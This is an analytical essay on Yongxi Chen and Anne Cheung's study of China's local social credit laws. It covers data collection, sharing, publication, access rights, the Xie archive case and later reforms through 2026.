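# "The Transparent Self Under Big Data Profiling": Yongxi Chen and Anne S. Y. Cheung on China's Social Credit Legislation

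## What did Chen and Cheung argue, and what is a "transparent self"?

China's social credit system is a set of state programmes that record, share and act on how well people and companies keep laws, contracts and official norms. The central government launched it nationally in 2014, but local governments and legislatures wrote the working rules on which records officials could gather and who could see them. In 2017, Yongxi Chen and Anne S. Y. Cheung, two legal scholars at the University of Hong Kong, assessed those local rules against international data protection principles in *The Transparent Self under Big Data Profiling*. They concluded that the rules gave citizens nominal rights to access their records and placed a few limits on what officials did with them, but gave citizens no meaningful control.

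According to their preprint, Chen was then a postdoctoral fellow in the university's law faculty and Cheung was a professor there. The preprint entered the university's repository in July 2017. The Journal of Comparative Law then published a nearly identical text in volume 12, issue 2, pages 356–378. The issue is dated 2017 but came out in February 2018, so the university's pages give both years, and some list the work as Chen and Cheung (2018). The latest enactment they surveyed dates from May 2017, when China had no general law on personal data.

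### From repaying loans to behaving well

The Chinese word for credit, *xinyong*, can mean financial creditworthiness or trustworthiness more broadly, and official policy moved from the narrow meaning to the broad one in about a decade. Chen and Cheung recount that in the early 2000s "social credit" was part of economic reform and aimed to make businesses and individuals better credit risks. The term then expanded to include integrity (*chengxin*), which meant keeping contracts and legal commitments. From 2011 the Communist Party and the central government applied it to both market regulation and the governance of society. By 2014 social credit records covered compliance with laws, administrative norms, moral standards and contract terms. Some Chinese scholars, including Lei Yancun, objected to combining a financial credit system with a system for social trustworthiness, but the broad usage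 prevailed in both official and academic writing.

This shift in meaning left individuals with less legal protection. National regulations of 2013 on the credit reporting industry gave individuals rights over their financial records, including the rights to consent to their use, see them and have them corrected. Those regulations did not cover the much wider class of records that government agencies hold. Chen and Cheung call these records "public credit information", a term from local legislation for records relevant to a person's trustworthiness that public authorities or public service providers generate or collect.

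Some local governments had acted early. In 2010 Suining County, in Jiangsu Province, began giving residents points for good behaviour and deducting them for bad. Residents lost points for traffic violations and for "illegally" petitioning higher authorities for help, so they could be penalised for complaining about the officials who scored them. A high score could speed up a promotion at work or an application for public housing. Chinese newspapers, including China Youth Daily and Beijing Times, criticised the programme heavily, but other governments went ahead with their own. Shanghai published a catalogue of more than 1,200 items for its system, about 1,000 of them on businesses, and in 2016 suggested adding filial piety, possibly measured by visits to one's parents. "How would they know? We don't know," Cheung told the HKU Bulletin (2018), the university's magazine. She guessed that the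 information might come from neighbours, parents or travel tickets.

China's cabinet, the State Council, set out the national blueprint in its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014). It complained of unsafe food and drugs, counterfeit goods, tax evasion and academic misconduct, and partly blamed the weak consequences for breaking trust. The plan covered four areas: government affairs, commerce, social conduct and the courts. The State Council wanted the basic laws, a credit investigation system covering all of society, and a working mechanism of rewards and punishments in place by 2020. When the government released the document, China Daily (2014) reported that identity card numbers would link the records so that different sectors could share them. The State Council also admitted that the existing mechanisms for protecting the people whose records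 were kept were flawed.

Chen and Cheung read the Outline as a plan to compile scores for every citizen and business in all four areas. The paragraph they cite for this lists the four areas but contains nothing about scores. They were more careful in the abstract of *The Transparent Self Under Big Data Profiling* (2017), where they expected a score or rank only "in certain contexts". Scholars later disagreed about whether the state scores citizens at all.

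### Joint punishment

Joint punishment has the most obvious effect on daily life of any part of the system. Many agencies, including some with no part in the original matter, impose sanctions at the same time for a single recorded breach. The model case is the judgment defaulter, a person the courts have publicly listed for not carrying out a judgment. In January 2016 the central planning agency, the Supreme People's Court, the central bank and other departments signed a memorandum on how each would treat people on that list.

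Chen and Cheung describe the penalties for defaulters, people who had defied a court. Defaulters could not buy air tickets or travel on high-speed trains, and by August 2016 the ban had stopped about five million attempts to buy a plane ticket. The civil service and public institutions would not hire them, and private schools had to turn away their children. The government also published their names on a national website, Credit China, so that employers and business partners could judge them for themselves. In May 2016 the State Council's *Guiding Opinions concerning Establishing and Perfecting Incentives for Promise-keeping* made joint punishment general policy and extended it to other serious breaches, such as those endangering public health and safety.

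The number of people officially labelled "discredited" grew quickly, and Chandler (2019), in *How China's Surveillance State Reflects 'Black Mirror'*, put it at more than 13 million. One of them was David Kong, who had failed to repay debts of about $240,000 after a publishing venture collapsed.

Chen and Cheung introduce these sanctions as the effects of a low social credit rating, but their own sources do not support this. The memorandum and the figure of five million both concern judgment defaulters, who could not buy plane tickets because a court had put their names on a list, not because their scores had fallen. This matters to the defaulter because an entry on the list can be traced to a particular judgment, whereas a score may mix any number of records in unknown proportions. The examples are still good evidence for another of Chen and Cheung's claims, that the system carries the consequences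 of one act into unrelated parts of a person's life.

### The transparent self and David Brin

The article's title comes from a remark in its introduction that individuals risk becoming "transparent selves before the state". The state can see more and more of them, but they do not know what counts towards their rating, how officials combine and interpret the data, or how anyone uses it. A footnote explains the phrase by referring to *The Transparent Society*, a late-1990s book by the physicist and science fiction writer David Brin. In Chen and Cheung's summary, Brin expected technology to bring about a transparent society. They reply that only powerless individuals have become transparent, while the state and large companies have stayed opaque.

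The short footnote is a little unfair to Brin. In the opening chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, Brin asks the reader to imagine two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police receive the pictures, while in the other, any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin thought the cameras were coming whatever legislators did, so the only real choice was who could watch. The first city is very close to what Chen and Cheung describe, and Brin presented it as the outcome to avoid.

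Chen and Cheung differ from Brin over the remedy. Brin had little faith in privacy laws because he thought the rich, the police and a technically skilled elite would always find ways round them, so he wanted citizens to have the power to watch those who watch them. Chen and Cheung want the law to restrain the watchers. In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) had already given a reason to prefer legal restraint. He argued that mutual disclosure cannot make unequal parties equal, because the stronger party gains more from each new fact. A police officer who learns a driver's name can search databases, open a file or add the driver to a watch list, while a driver who learns the officer's name can do nothing comparable. Much the same applies to social credit, since a citizen who knew everything about the planning agency still could not bar its officials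 from taking a train.

Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, replied that openness was meant to solve the very problem of unequal power. Citizens pool their strength in campaigning organisations, rival elites check one another, and judges throw out cases when police arrest people for filming officers. This is a fair answer for a country with independent courts and free association, but it applies much less to a one-party state. When an interviewer for the online journal Switch raised that difficulty, Brin pointed to a chapter on global transparency and the threat that power elites would see in the new flows of data. Chen and Cheung's evidence from the Chinese courts is discouraging, since judges had refused to let people read even their own personal archives, the lifelong dossiers that schools and employers keep on them.

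### The argument and its yardstick

Chen and Cheung argue that China's local social credit laws leave individuals with no effective say over what information the state holds on them or how it uses it. These laws let the authorities gather a very broad range of records without the consent of the people concerned. Agencies can then share the records with each other, and in part with companies and the public, for purposes that may be unrelated to why the records were first made. The law does little to limit either the collection or the sharing. In 2017 China had a criminal ban on unlawful trade in personal data, a consumer protection clause and a new cybersecurity law for online data, but no general statute on personal data, and many of the local provisions on access and correction created no right that a person could enforce in court.

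Chen and Cheung trace the gaps to the system's purpose and to habits of secrecy that the party-state has kept since before the reform era. Joint punishment works only if a record made for one purpose can be used for many others. Under the rule of purpose limitation, an organisation may use personal data only for the purpose for which it collected them, unless the person consents or a law allows more. The rule would therefore restrict joint punishment, the system's main instrument. For this reason, Chen and Cheung call for substantial revision of the local laws, and ideally a national law, but are not hopeful. If the government builds what it has planned, they write, the distance between the system and "wishful suggestions on legal reform" may grow.

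The Planning Outline covered the whole country, but it is a statement of policy that sets out what ministries and provinces should build. Since 2014, the rules on which records go in, who may consult them and what the people on record can do about them had come mainly from pilot legislation in provinces and cities. Chen and Cheung concentrate on five enactments that they consider typical. Two are local regulations, passed by people's congresses, from the city of Wuxi (2015) and Hubei Province (2017). Three are administrative rules, which local governments issue on their own authority, from Shanghai (2015), Wuhan (2016) and Hangzhou (2016). Chen and Cheung do not explain why they consider these five typical, and more than 35 local governments had joined the system by 2016, so their statements about local legislation in general should be read with some caution.

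Chen and Cheung took their standard from the privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states. The current version (OECD, 2013) contains eight basic principles, and they chose the three that most directly concern a person's control over data.

The collection limitation principle requires limits on collecting personal data, and requires that the data be collected by lawful and fair means and, "where appropriate", with the person's knowledge or consent. The use limitation principle forbids disclosing or using the data for any purpose other than the one specified when they were collected, unless the person consents or the law authorises it. The individual participation principle gives people the right to find out whether an organisation holds data on them, and to receive those data within a reasonable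 time, in intelligible form and without excessive charge. If the organisation refuses, it must give reasons, and the person may challenge the refusal. A person may also challenge the data and, if successful, have them erased, corrected or completed.

China is not a member of the OECD, which only invites non-members to adhere, so a local rule that fails the test is not unlawful for that reason. The test also requires consent only "where appropriate", and a legislature can authorise new uses by passing a law, as a local people's congress does when it orders agencies to share records. A defender of the system could therefore argue that the Wuxi and Hubei regulations satisfy the wording of the use principle. But the OECD asks governments to keep exceptions for public policy as few as possible, and a rule that opens most records to most agencies is hard to describe as an exception.

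Chen and Cheung also left out the openness principle, the one closest to their title. It holds that people should have ready means of learning what personal data exist, what the main purposes of their use are and who controls them. Their complaint about the transparent self is largely that Chinese citizens could not learn these things. Cheung doubted that the traditional approach was enough. She told the HKU Bulletin that rules of notice and consent depend on the collector having a specific purpose in mind, whereas users of big data collect first and discover the purpose later. She favoured regulating by risk and harm instead.

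### What the authors did not know

Chen and Cheung acknowledge how little anyone outside the government could establish in 2017. The two authors did not know how far private companies shared data with the state, whether any algorithm produced ratings, or how officials used the data in practice. They were also unsure which kinds of data would enter the system or what could be done about errors.

Chen and Cheung are not quite consistent about company data. They state as fact that China's internet giants share data with the government for social credit, but on the next page they list the extent of that sharing among the unknowns. There was reason to suspect sharing. The national statistics bureau had signed agreements on big data with 11 large companies in 2013, and in 2016 Jack Ma, the co-founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, urged 1.5 million political and legal officials to use internet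 data against crime and terrorism. Alibaba also ran a voluntary rating, Sesame Credit. None of this shows that the government was adding shopping or social media records to its files on individuals.

The article gives one concrete example of rating, from Shanghai, where the social credit authority had commissioned a credit rating company to develop comprehensive scores for 24 million residents from their public credit information. Chen and Cheung thought the scores would probably become an important part of the city's joint punishment scheme, but they did not report that officials had yet used them in that way. They are more cautious about the country as a whole. In the conclusion they call the system "potentially capable" of tracking, profiling and rating each individual, based mainly on what the law permitted and what the government planned.

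## What did the local rules let the authorities collect, share and publish?

The local rules let government agencies collect almost any record of their own dealings with a person, share it with one another without the person's consent, and publish some of it under the person's name. Private companies faced tighter limits, at least on paper. The five enactments that Chen and Cheung chose have similar rules on collection and differ most on publication. A dash in the table means that Chen and Cheung cite no provision on the point.

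| | Shanghai (2015) | Wuxi (2015) | Wuhan (2016) | Hangzhou (2016) | Hubei (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Government rule | Congress regulation | Government rule | Government rule | Congress regulation |
| Notice when a negative record is transferred | No | No | No | No | Yes, with exceptions |
| Bulk access for credit firms | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Publication of records on individuals | Authority decides | Generally secret | Generally secret | Authority decides | Public unless law says otherwise |
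| Expiry of negative records | 5 years | – | 5 years | 5 years | – |

### Collection without consent

Agencies created records in the course of their ordinary work. A tax office that caught someone evading tax, for example, sent the record to the database of the local social credit authority, usually the development and reform department (the local planning agency). That department, rather than the local legislature, largely decided which kinds of record to take in, although in Hubei the provincial government had to approve the list. The database held identity details such as ID and social security numbers, along with awards and "discrediting information", the negative part of the file. This covered unpaid fees, administrative penalties, cheating in state exams, fare dodging and disturbances in hospitals by patients unhappy with their treatment.

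Agencies did not need the person's consent to any of this, and no purpose limitation rule bound them. The local rules did ban some sensitive data, namely genes, blood types, fingerprints, illnesses and religious beliefs. Only Hubei required officials to tell people when a negative record moved to the shared database, and other laws or regulations could waive that requirement.

The State Council's *Regulations on the Credit Reporting Industry* (2013), which cover financial credit, were stricter than the local rules. Under these regulations, a credit reporting company needs a person's consent to collect personal information, unless the law already requires its disclosure, and a bank must inform a borrower before it reports a bad debt. The local rules copied the regulations' list of banned data but left out the consent rule, so a record of a fine had less protection than a record of a missed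 loan payment. Local lawmakers could do this because Article 2 of the regulations exempts state bodies carrying out their duties.

Chen and Cheung's objection to the lack of consent is weaker for agency records than for records from outside government. A tax office could not sensibly need an evader's consent to record the evasion, and the OECD principle requires consent only where appropriate. Wuxi and Hubei, however, also let the authorities gather records from credit firms, industry associations or the media. Hangzhou accepted reports from members of the public, after checking them with the person concerned and the responsible agency. Of these, only Hubei required consent for records from non-state organisations. Shanghai's experience suggests that such a requirement might not have achieved much. Its 2003 provisions also required consent for non-government records, yet the city's database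 included records of car rentals, overdue library books and electricity payments collected without it.

The Shanghai legislature's *Social Credit Regulations* (2017), which Chen and Cheung knew only in draft, followed within weeks of the last enactment in the article. They introduced some restraint by limiting the handling of credit information to what was lawful, objective and necessary, and by prohibiting anyone from unlawfully collecting, selling or publishing individuals' credit information. But China still had no general statute defining when collection was unlawful.

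The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, filled that gap. Anyone who handles personal data must have a clear and reasonable purpose, collect only what that purpose requires, and tell people beforehand who is handling their data and why. Consent is one of several legal grounds in Article 13, but an agency does not need it when handling the data is necessary to carry out a statutory duty. The law treats biometric, religious and medical data as sensitive and permits their use only for a specific purpose and where there is sufficient need, which is a higher threshold than for other data.

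Articles 33 to 37 apply the law to state bodies. An agency must follow the powers and procedures set out in laws or administrative regulations and may not go further than its duties require. It must also notify the person, unless the law requires secrecy or notice would impede its work. Administrative regulations here are those enacted by the State Council, so on a strict reading a city's own regulation is not enough to authorise an agency to handle personal data. The sanctions for state bodies are mild. They can be ordered to correct their conduct, and the officials responsible may be disciplined, whereas a company can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its annual turnover.

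The central government had meanwhile begun to limit what could count as credit information. In December 2020 the State Council's General Office issued guiding opinions that called for national catalogues of credit records and punishments, and for sanctions proportionate to the breach. It also told agencies to obtain consent before collecting personal credit information, unless laws or regulations provided otherwise. Local regulations fall within that exception, so a legislature such as Wuxi's could still let agencies collect the information without consent.

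The catalogue has probably made more practical difference. The 2025 edition of the *National Basic Catalogue of Public Credit Information*, issued by the National Development and Reform Commission and the People's Bank of China, lists 13 categories. Agencies may not put anything else in a credit record unless a law, a regulation or a central policy document allows it. The catalogue also defines public credit information more narrowly than some local rules did. The Shanghai government's *Measures on Collecting and Using Public Credit Information* (2015) included records from public enterprises and mass organisations, whereas the catalogue covers only state bodies and organisations with legal authority to manage public affairs. It has no entry for overdue library books or for visits to one's parents, which Shanghai had once considered. Electricity payments appear only among the records that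 businesses may volunteer.

The categories are still broad and include unpaid taxes, breaches of contract by state-funded trainee teachers, and a blacklist for people who evade military duties. The legal basis for some entries is weak. The only authority given for the blacklists on public rental housing and social assistance is the Planning Outline, whose planning period ended in 2020. A local regulation can also justify a local supplement. GMT8 Press (2026), in *National Development and Reform Commission*, reported in April 2026 that a new edition, again with 13 categories, had replaced the 2025 one and would be valid for two years.

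The *Social Credit Regulations* (2026) passed by the legislature of Chaoyang, a city in Liaoning Province, illustrate how these changes fit together. They took effect on 1 September 2026 and require collection to follow the national, provincial and city catalogues. Agencies must tell people about findings of misconduct, even minor ones, and explain the facts, the basis and the likely consequences. People also have a right to know how the authorities collect, process and share their information. In 2017 only Hubei had required anything similar. But agencies in Chaoyang still do not need consent, and the regulations omit even the old list of banned data.

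### Sharing between agencies

Once a record was in the database, other agencies could consult it in the course of their duties. The State Council made sharing the general rule for government data in 2016 and gave credit information as an example. By December of that year, the national platform held records from 37 central departments and all 31 provincial-level regions. In many cases agencies had to check the records, chiefly when they issued licences, imposed penalties, bought goods, granted subsidies or managed civil servants.

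The local rules gave individuals no right to object. They also gave the agency that supplied a record no way to limit how others used it, even though the State Council's 2016 measures allowed a recipient to use shared data only for a specified purpose. Wuxi required a log of who had viewed or altered records, while Shanghai and Hangzhou told agencies to set procedures for authorising their own staff. These safeguards may catch an official who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity, but they do not protect a person whose old fine counts against an unrelated application, because the official who consults the record is following the rules.

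The Personal Information Protection Law gives people a general right to restrict or refuse the handling of their data, except where laws or administrative regulations provide otherwise. The necessity test should in principle prevent an agency from opening a file that is irrelevant to its decision.

Central policy has continued to favour wider sharing. In March 2025 the general offices of the Communist Party and the State Council issued a guideline of 23 measures on the social credit system. Backer (2025) reproduced it with an English translation in *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System*. The guideline's seventh measure makes sharing the rule and non-sharing the exception. According to the State Council of China's English summary, the planning agency counted "insufficient sharing and openness of credit information" among the system's remaining problems, though it also promised to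 guard against excessive collection. Chen and Cheung, by contrast, had wanted stronger limits on use.

Chaoyang's regulations require agencies to consult credit records when they recruit or promote state employees and when they vet candidates for the local people's congress. Officials who fail to make these checks may face discipline, so they have a reason to consult the file even when it seems irrelevant. Officials may also face discipline for adding punishments without legal authority.

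### Private firms, Sesame Credit and Shanghai's scores

Private companies needed a person's authorisation to see unpublished records, and Hangzhou required it in writing. Yet all five enactments required the authorities to help credit firms develop products from the data. Shanghai, Wuhan and Hangzhou also let firms access the database in bulk if they met certain security conditions. The risk of bulk access was that an authority would hand over records before everyone in them had agreed. Chen and Cheung cite no such provision in the two congress regulations.

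Chen and Cheung's example is Sesame Credit, which Alibaba introduced in 2015 for users of its payment service, Alipay. Scores ran from 350 to 950, and anything above 600 counted as creditworthy. The company looked at how much people spent, what they bought and how their friends spent and borrowed. A user with 750 points or more could use a fast security lane at Beijing's airport, and scores also affected insurance premiums, placement on dating sites and the chance of adopting a pet from a shelter. They thought many people would find it hard to stay out of the scheme.

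Sesame Credit also used government records, including those of Shanghai and Hangzhou. The company said it provided scores only to users who had subscribed and authorised access to their information. But a score appeared as soon as a user accepted the service agreement. Chen and Cheung inferred from this that the company had probably already collected and processed the data on every user, and that the agreement merely gave it "retrospective authorisation". This would have broken both cities' rules.

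The inference is reasonable, but the speed of the score does not prove it. A company with a fast connection to the government databases could request the records and calculate a score within seconds of the user clicking "accept". The article does not report what passed between the databases and the company before then. An audit of the access logs could have settled the question, but Chen and Cheung do not mention one.

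In January 2015 the central bank told eight companies, including Sesame Credit, to prepare for licences to run personal credit reporting businesses. Two years later it decided not to issue the licences, partly because some applicants had abused personal data. In late 2016 Alibaba used high Sesame scores for a commercial purpose far removed from credit, which was to decide who could join a new social networking service. It closed the service and apologised after reports of indecent content.

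Retrospective authorisation would be much harder to defend under the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires a company to give notice before it handles the data and requires any consent to be informed, voluntary and explicit. The 2025 guideline calls for rules on the authorised commercial use of public credit information and forbids firms to use it without authorisation or beyond the authorised scope. It also encourages the market for products based on this information, so consent and commercial development are still in tension.

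Shanghai planned to have its residents scored by a credit rating company that also sold ratings and advice to local consumers. The company would receive public records for this official task while having a business interest in using them for its own products. Chen and Cheung found no local legislation regulating such outsourcing, though they did not show that the company had misused any records.

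The later Personal Information Protection Law addresses this gap fairly directly. It requires a body that outsources data processing to agree with the contractor on the purpose, method and duration, and to supervise the work. The contractor may not use the data for anything else. The law also requires algorithmic decisions to be transparent and fair. If a decision has a major effect on a person's rights, that person can demand an explanation, and can refuse the decision if an algorithm alone made it.

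The fourth measure of the 2025 guideline allows local governments to rate individuals, but it presents the ratings as a reference for rewards and strictly forbids including private information or anything unrelated to credit. Using a Shanghai-style score as a basis for punishment would be hard to reconcile with that measure.

### Publication

Publication was itself a punishment. Under the Planning Outline, public criticism was meant to put moral pressure on people with serious negative records, and businesses were expected to treat them less favourably. The local rules differed on how much to publish. Wuxi and Wuhan generally did not make records on individuals public, while Hubei required all public credit information to be published unless laws or regulations provided otherwise. Shanghai and Hangzhou let the social credit authority decide.

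The national rules on open government offered little privacy protection. The 2007 regulations exempted private information from disclosure, but let an agency release it if secrecy would seriously harm the public interest. Earlier research by Chen had found that local agencies tended to refuse activists who asked for penalty decisions, although anonymised copies would have let the public check how officials used their powers. For social credit, the central authorities then ordered agencies to publish penalty decisions with the names of the people punished, which exposed those people more than the officials who imposed the penalties.

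Chen and Cheung object mainly that very different offences received the same exposure. They accept that the public may need to know who sold unsafe food, and that naming judgment defaulters may be necessary because so many people evade court orders. But "serious" misconduct also included deliberate refusal to perform legal obligations, which covered every evasion of an administrative penalty, however small. Officials decide on these penalties less openly and impartially than courts do, and a court may later overturn them. Publishing such a penalty as a mark of bad character therefore gives it more weight than it deserves.

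Some lawyers in mainland China similarly warned that the Shanghai draft could expose private matters, such as an illness concealed before marriage or infidelity to a spouse. The Supreme People's Court already kept the full names of parties in marriage cases out of its online judgments. However, leading civil law scholars defined private information as information that did not concern the public interest or other people, so an agency could argue that a breach of the law was not private.

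Several changes since 2017 respond to the complaint about unequal offences. The 2020 opinions required a clear legal basis or the person's consent for publishing personal information, and required agencies to mask it where necessary. The revised Administrative Penalty Law of 2021 requires agencies to publish penalty decisions that have "a certain social impact", rather than all penalty decisions. The 2025 guideline directs ministries to grade negative records by severity, and Chaoyang sorts them into minor, ordinary and serious. But the guideline also calls for new blacklists in the property market, the internet and recruitment.

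The one firm limit in the local rules was that negative records expired after five years, after which nobody was to disclose or use them. The five years could run from the act or from the creation of the record. If officials discovered and recorded a fraud four years after it happened, the record could be disclosed or used for one year under the first method and five under the second. Shanghai and Hangzhou counted from the act. The article's footnotes cite Wuhan for both methods, so one of the references is probably a mistake.

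Expiry did not help people much once someone had copied their records. None of the local laws regulated what employers, credit firms or websites did with published information, and Chen and Cheung considered this omission perilous. Central policy encouraged reuse in financial credit reports and commercial rankings. A person could wait five years for the official entry to disappear and still lose a job because of a private copy.

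The later rules are more useful to the individual here. The Personal Information Protection Law allows others to use published personal data only within reasonable limits, and requires consent if the use would greatly affect the person's rights. Under the 2025 guideline, credit firms must keep their copies consistent with the national Credit China website in content and duration. The *Measures for the Administration of Credit Repair* also stop the national platform from sharing a record with such firms once the person has completed credit repair. These rules should reach companies that regularly receive data from the platform, but an employer who saved a page years ago is much harder to find.

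### The missing national law

Chen and Cheung's preferred remedy was a national law on social credit, but China does not appear to have enacted one by December 2026. In November 2022 the government published a draft, the *Law on Building the Social Credit System (Draft for Public Comment)*, with chapters on credit information and the protection of rights. The 2025 guideline called for progress towards enacting the law. The page *Social Credit System Development Law* on NPC Observer, a website that follows China's national legislature, still listed it as not enacted in January 2026.

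The legislature did not seem to be rushing the social credit law. In April, the National People's Congress Standing Committee (2026) revised its legislative plan, which listed 15 bills for continued debate and 19 for a first reading. The social credit law was not among them, or among the projects named for preparatory work. The plan left room for urgent additions, but NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) did not include social credit among the headline topics of the August session. Since a Chinese bill normally goes through three readings, enactment by December would have required unusual speed.

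The delay matters because, under the Personal Information Protection Law, agencies' powers are supposed to come from national laws or administrative regulations. But many of the detailed powers over social credit still come from local regulations and policy documents.

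## Could people see, correct or challenge their records?

In 2017 most local rules let people see their own records and dispute mistakes, but in most places people could not go to court if an agency refused their request. This is the main reason Chen and Cheung call the rights nominal. A national law has since given everyone a right to sue, at least on paper, but people still have little access to their own personal archives.

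People could read their records after proving their identity to the authority or website operator that held them. If they disputed an entry, the body that had created or held it had to check it and correct or delete any error. Chen and Cheung commended local lawmakers for borrowing these steps from the rules on financial credit.

Most of the rules took a legal form that could not give people a new right to sue. Chinese courts mainly heard claims that an agency had violated rights of the person or property rights, and according to Chen and Cheung, these did not include privacy. To protect any other interest, a person could sue only if a law or regulation specifically allowed it. A local regulation passed by a people's congress could create such a right, but an administrative rule issued by a city government could not. Hangzhou had only an administrative rule, so a resident could ask a court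 to review a fine, but the rule gave them no right to sue if the authority refused to correct the date on its record of the fine, even though a wrong date could delay the record's expiry.

Chen and Cheung list only Shaanxi Province and the cities of Wuxi and Taizhou as having local regulations that recognised rights to both access and correction. Hubei may belong on the list too. They classify its 2017 enactment as a local regulation and cite it on notice, consent and publication, but they don't explain why it is missing from the list or cite any provision in it on access or correction. Hubei may not have granted these rights, or Chen and Cheung may have written the list before the regulation passed in May 2017 and not updated it. If Hubei did grant them, two of their five typical enactments created enforceable rights instead of one, but most of the country still had none.

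Article 25 of the State Council's 2007 national regulations on open government information also let people request records about themselves, such as tax payments and social security information, and ask for corrections. Chen and Cheung accept that many social credit records arguably fell within this article, so their statement that enforcement depended on local regulations is too strong. A Hangzhou resident with a wrong tax record had at least an arguable case under national law. But Chen and Cheung thought the courts had weakened Article 25 to keep personal archives secret.

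### Xie v. Education Bureau of Rugao City

The Communist Party set up the personal archive system in 1956. A person's school opens the file, and state employers later add appraisals, political activities, awards, punishments and job changes. The historian Tong Lam writes in *The People's Algorithms* that the files could affect promotion, housing and admission to the party, although most rural residents had none. Since the 1980s, government-run "talent exchange centres" have kept files for people outside state employment. Many people now need their file to prove they are entitled to social insurance, and Lam reports a growing number of disputes over errors and losses.

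In 1983 the education authority dismissed Xie, a primary school teacher in Rugao, a city in Jiangsu Province, for allegedly violating family planning policy. Decades later he requested his file under the open-government regulations to find out how officials had reached the decision. The education bureau refused, citing the 1991 Cadre Archives Regulations, which barred people from consulting their own files or those of close relatives. In October 2011 the Rugao court upheld the refusal, ruling that personal archives were not government information.

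Chen and Cheung argue that the court misapplied the law. The open-government regulations, which the State Council issued in 2007, defined government information as information that an agency makes or obtains while exercising its powers and keeps in recorded form. This clearly covers a teacher's file in an education bureau. The 1991 rule ranked lower despite its title, because the State Archives Administration, a State Council department, issued it together with the party's Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. Chen and Cheung conclude that the court should have followed the higher and newer regulations under China's rules on conflicts between laws.

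This seems right as a matter of state law, and the difference in rank would be enough. But the ranking covers only state enactments, and one of the two bodies behind the 1991 rule was a party organ. A local judge who ignored the rule would have set aside an instruction from the department that manages officials nationwide. Chen and Cheung recognise this when they conclude that the party-state's archive regime overrides national legislation in practice.

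In 2014, the official court news website published a defence of the ruling. Chen and Cheung attribute it to the Supreme People's Court in their main text, but their footnote identifies the writer as a staff member of the court that had decided the case, so it has less authority than the main text suggests. The writer argued that the files affected pay, social security and party membership, were an important feature of China's personnel system, and contained party and state secrets. The effect on pay and social security is a better reason to let people check their files than to withhold the files from them.

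On secrecy, Chen and Cheung answer that no law or regulation classified personal archives in general as state secrets. The idea did have a basis in party rules. The Organization Department's *Cadre Archives Regulations* (1980) classified officials' files as party secrets, but this did not make every teacher's file a state secret in law. The current *Regulations on Cadre Personnel Archives Work* (2018) distinguish secret material from material that affects personal privacy, which would be unnecessary if every file were secret.

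Chen and Cheung cite three further cases from 2016, in Jiangsu, Shandong and Inner Mongolia, in which courts also relied on the 1991 rule to block access. Two of the decisions came from intermediate courts and one from a provincial high court, so Xie was not just one local court's mistake. They write that Xie "set the tone", but three similar results do not show that the later judges were following it, since all the courts could have been responding to the same party rule.

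Research on a wider group of cases also suggests that individuals face difficulties. Zhang, Xu and Zhou (2023), in *Research on the Influencing Factors of the Judgment Results of Archival Administrative Litigation*, examined 342 judgments issued since 2000. Outcomes correlated with the court's level, the defendant's rank, and whether the plaintiff had a lawyer or offered evidence. The researchers recommended more protection for plaintiffs and clearer rules on what people could sue over. The sample covers archive disputes generally, so it does not show how often people win access to their own files.

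### Did archive secrecy spread to social credit?

Chen and Cheung feared that courts and officials would treat social credit records like personal archives. Both kinds of record assess how well people follow official rules. The 2014 Planning Outline called for "integrity archives" on civil servants and several professions, and for "credit archives" on all citizens for matters such as traffic violations. In 2016 the State Council's General Office also wanted universities to record cheating, unpaid loans and false job applications, which students' personal archives already covered.

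Because the two systems overlap, the same fact could appear in both kinds of file, but the secrecy rule for one would not necessarily apply to the other. A university could keep a student's personal archive closed and still let the student see a social credit entry about the same unpaid loan. The court cases in the article all concern personal archives, and Chen and Cheung report none in which a court refused access to a social credit record. Under the local social credit rules they studied, however, people were invited to look at their records. Chen and Cheung rightly say only that archive secrecy "may extend" to social credit and that the relationship between the two systems was unclear.

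They also argue that both systems are meant to select people who meet standards approved by the state. Lam sees more of a change, arguing that the old files were meant to monitor ideological loyalty, whereas social credit is concerned with trustworthiness as a condition for doing business. If so, officials have less reason to hide social credit records, because the system works partly by telling people that they have a bad record and what the consequences will be.

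Later evidence confirms that the social credit system is linked to the personal archives, but not that the archives' secrecy has spread to social credit records. The 2018 archive regulations, which replaced the 1991 rule, describe officials' files as "an important part of the social credit system". They require the files to include regulators' records of dishonest conduct and court findings that the person is a judgment defaulter. The original records do not become secret, but the person also has to worry about a second copy in the archive, which they have little chance of seeing. The regulations provide for correcting problems found in official checks of the file, but have no procedure for removing a defaulter record after the court has taken the person off its list.

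### A national right to sue

The December 2016 draft of Shanghai's social credit regulations gave people the right to see and correct their records, and the version the legislature adopted in June 2017 kept both rights. By Chen and Cheung's test this was an improvement, because a regulation passed by the legislature could give Shanghai residents enforceable rights that the city government's 2015 rule could not. It did not help people in cities that had only administrative rules.

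The revised open-government regulations of 2019 were less helpful to someone in Xie's position. People can still ask an agency to correct inaccurate records about themselves if they have evidence. But agencies may now withhold internal information on personnel management and the case files behind enforcement decisions. The Henan provincial government (2022) issued a template refusal letter for each. An education bureau could now refuse Xie's request as a personnel matter, without having to claim that his file was not government information.

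The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 made the largest change. Under Articles 45 and 46, people may consult and copy their personal data and have errors corrected. Article 50 requires the body holding the data to give reasons if it refuses such a request, and allows the person to sue. The law also applies to state bodies, so it supplies the specific national provision that Chen and Cheung found missing in 2017. A resident of Hangzhou should no longer need a local regulation to challenge a refusal.

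The right of access has exceptions where the law requires confidentiality, or where informing the person would impede a state body's duties. Article 72 also gives priority to any special rules in national laws on personal data in government archives. The 2018 archive regulations are party rules, not national law, so on the wording of Article 72 they should not override the right of access. But before 2021 the courts had not accepted Chen and Cheung's similar argument about the rank of the 1991 rule, and a judge who wanted to keep a file closed could still rely on the exceptions for confidentiality and official duties.

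The archive rules have become slightly more flexible. The 2018 regulations omit the express ban on consulting one's own file, and they let officials and their relatives ask the personnel department to have the file consulted for purposes such as notarisation or litigation. This might help someone who needs to prove a starting date for a pension claim, but it does not give a general right to read the file.

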